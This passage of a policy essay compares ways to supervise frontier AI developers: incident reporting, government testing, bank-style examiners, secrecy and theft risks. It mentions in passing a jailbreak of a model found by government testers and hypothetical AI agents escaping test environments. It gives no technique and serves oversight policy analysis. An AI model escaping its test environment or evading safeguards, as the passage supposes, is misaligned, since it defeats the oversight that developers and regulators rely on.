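Under an executive order from the governor, California is reconsidering its definition. LawAI recommends basing it on observable events instead of judgments about risk. Such events would include a model carrying out a cyberattack or someone copying unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. LawAI also wants developers to report near misses, keep evidence for five years, and answer the state's demands for records and testimony. Defining incidents by observable events would help most, because it would leave developers little room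 to decide that an incident doesn't count.

### Government testing by agreement

Two government bodies test AI models before release, but neither can demand access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on companies' consent. It has said from the start that it isn't a regulator and won't certify a model as safe.

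The public knows little about the terms of these agreements, including how much say a company has over publication. Both institutes have published test results, some of them unwelcome. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way past all the relevant safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

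Information that a company gives CAISI has some protection from public disclosure, because Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers confidential commercial information. The same exemption covered the nuclear industry's reports. Lying to CAISI would also probably be a crime, because 18 U.S.C. 1001 covers material lies to a federal agency even when the speaker volunteered to talk. METR can't offer its interviewees that exemption or threaten them with prosecution under that law. Even with CAISI, though, a developer can decline to mention a problem or stop sending models.

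In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make testing by CAISI mandatory but would not let CAISI block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's main requirements, including outside audits and comparable safety reports, depend on steps the plan doesn't spell out. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted mandatory tests, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He thought President Trump's executive order on AI should require them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

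### Does any regulator have an examiner's powers?

The European Commission comes closest to having a bank examiner's powers. It can demand documents from a provider of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine. But the Commission uses these powers case by case. The EU AI Act sets no regular cycle of examinations, and no Commission staff are stationed at a developer's offices.

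American officials have less formal power but may have more influence. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers who don't know which facts will delay a release have a reason to share as few as possible, so they could be less candid than they would be with an examiner.

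### Proposals for AI examiners

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for examiners in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Wills defines supervision as broad powers to gather information combined with wide discretion to act on it. Because discretion is risky, Wills would use supervision only where no other kind of regulation could work, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much freedom, and supervision could succeed. Wills argues that frontier AI meets these conditions because fixed rules go out of date too quickly.

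In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff at any level. They could start with informal advice and go as far as delaying a release or revoking a license. Wills expects companies to cooperate partly because openness can earn them lighter treatment, an exchange that Kaplow and Shavell's theory of self-reporting recommends.

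*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills, compares AI supervision with bank supervision in more detail. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so similar teams would be affordable. The essay proposes that supervisors read models' reasoning and logs of their actions, and it treats confidentiality as one of the main ways to secure a company's cooperation. It also concedes that supervisors depend on companies to sort the information for them. Banks make staff use company messaging so that supervisors can read it later, but two bankers can still talk privately in person.

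Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a team of government examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's, check each developer's safety practices. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had automated their research, and report any material change within four business days. The plan would penalize knowingly false statements and missing records. It would protect a developer that corrected its own filing in good faith, and nobody would be penalized "for a truthful disclosure alone".

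That last promise is valuable, but a developer that truthfully reported breaking a safety standard could still be penalized for the breach. Denmark's aviation law goes further by generally barring the authorities from using a pilot's report to punish that pilot. Full immunity would be hard to defend for a company that had knowingly run a dangerous experiment, but it might make sense for a mistake that the company caught and reported within days.

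Amodei's November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would legally require much of what Anthropic now allows voluntarily. Developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the wait depended on the developer's own account of how much stronger the model was, an honest account could delay that use by three months. Evaluators would therefore need to measure the improvement themselves.

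The plan's predecessor, the June 2026 framework described in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, relied more on publication than on secrecy. Each developer would publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of them. Quartz (2026) reports that the government could also block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. A developer that hires its own evaluator has some influence over it, as Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi had over PwC, but publishing the review would make disagreements harder to hide.

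The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less demanding. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

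The directors' committee is the accord's most useful feature for candor, because an auditor misled by managers could take the matter to the directors, as a financial auditor can. But a financial auditor must tell the SEC if the board then ignores a serious illegal act, and the accord gives its auditors no government body to tell.

| | Compelled access | Secrecy | Lawyers' advice | Penalty for concealment |
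|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Yes, as a condition of training large models | Secure handling of company information | Left open | Delayed releases or a lost license |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes, by government examiners | Confidential filings, exempt from records requests | No protection against waiver | Yes, for knowing falsehoods and missing records |
| Amodei | Yes, by evaluators and testers | The June version favored publication | Left open | Left open |
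| White House Accord | No | Left to each contract | No protection against waiver | None |

The column on lawyers' advice matters because, after an incident, a company's lawyers often run the internal investigation and write the frankest account of what happened. A law that created AI examiners without a clause like section 1828(x) would discourage developers from sharing that account, which may be their best evidence.

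### Would security agencies use the files?

A developer might fear that an examiner would pass its findings to the military or the intelligence agencies. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because in early 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a "supply chain risk", ordered its products out of department systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using Claude on department work.

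A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a procurement statute, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the designation. A company that told an examiner how well its new model could hack might therefore attract a government customer it didn't want, or give a hostile department information to use against it.

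In that dispute, the government acted on what Anthropic had said openly in contract talks, so keeping examiners out would not have prevented it. Congress could also limit how agencies use examiners' files. NASA keeps pilots' names from the aviation regulator, and nuclear inspectors could read the industry's own evaluations but could not base enforcement on them. A similar rule could bar the Pentagon from using an AI examiner's findings in a procurement dispute.

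The rule would need exceptions. Arnold and Llerena want states to share more with the federal government, because only it can respond properly to a threat to national security. If foreign spies steal a model's weights, the FBI needs to know at once. An exception for thefts and imminent attacks would cover most of what the agencies need for defense without giving them a list of model abilities they might want to use. Developers would still have to trust the government to obey the rule, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives them some reason to doubt it will.

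### Would a government copy get stolen?

Hackers read the OCC's email for 21 months, and they would have found an AI examiner's files at least as interesting. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model, while a stolen bank examination report provides only information about the bank.

*Certified Safe* (2024) replies that governments can keep valuable designs safe. The FAA holds detailed plans from aircraft makers and its rules protect them from public requests, and the plans are not regularly stolen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a thief would still need a factory to use a stolen aircraft design.

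A better answer is to leave the weights with the developer. The essay on dedicated supervision proposes that examiners inspect a model's internal workings at the company's offices instead of taking a copy. It also suggests they would seldom need to see training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Bank regulators adopted the same method in July 2026 for their most sensitive documents. Examiners would still need notes, and notes about an unfixed weakness would be valuable to a thief, but losing them would do much less damage than losing the model.

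Companies lose secrets too. Transformer cites a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was inadequate for such dangerous capabilities. An examiner who checked a developer's security might prevent more thefts than the examiner's own files enabled, though nobody has measured either risk.

### Would secrecy hide dangers from the public?

If a developer told an examiner in confidence that its agents had learned to escape a common type of test environment, other developers using that type would need to know, and companies whose systems the agents could reach might too. Bank-style secrecy would keep the warning within the government, much as nuclear regulators dropped public notices about faulty valves after the industry's own organization had warned plants privately.

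The law can warn others about a weakness without publishing everything a developer disclosed. LawAI proposes letting California send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same weakness and publish anonymized findings quickly in urgent cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require public summaries of developers' safety and oversight work but keep the commercially sensitive parts of their filings confidential. Developers would still have some fear of publicity, because anonymity protects a frontier developer less than it protects a pilot.

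Publicity also lets people outside government investigate incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including staff at OpenAI's competitors, worked out many of the important questions about the Hugging Face break-in within days. Outside researchers also found the agents on the German wiki. Regulators could publish the basic facts of an incident once the developer had fixed the weakness, and keep the developer's internal records and its staff's candid explanations confidential. Telling an examiner about an escape would then harm a company little more than waiting for somebody else to notice it.
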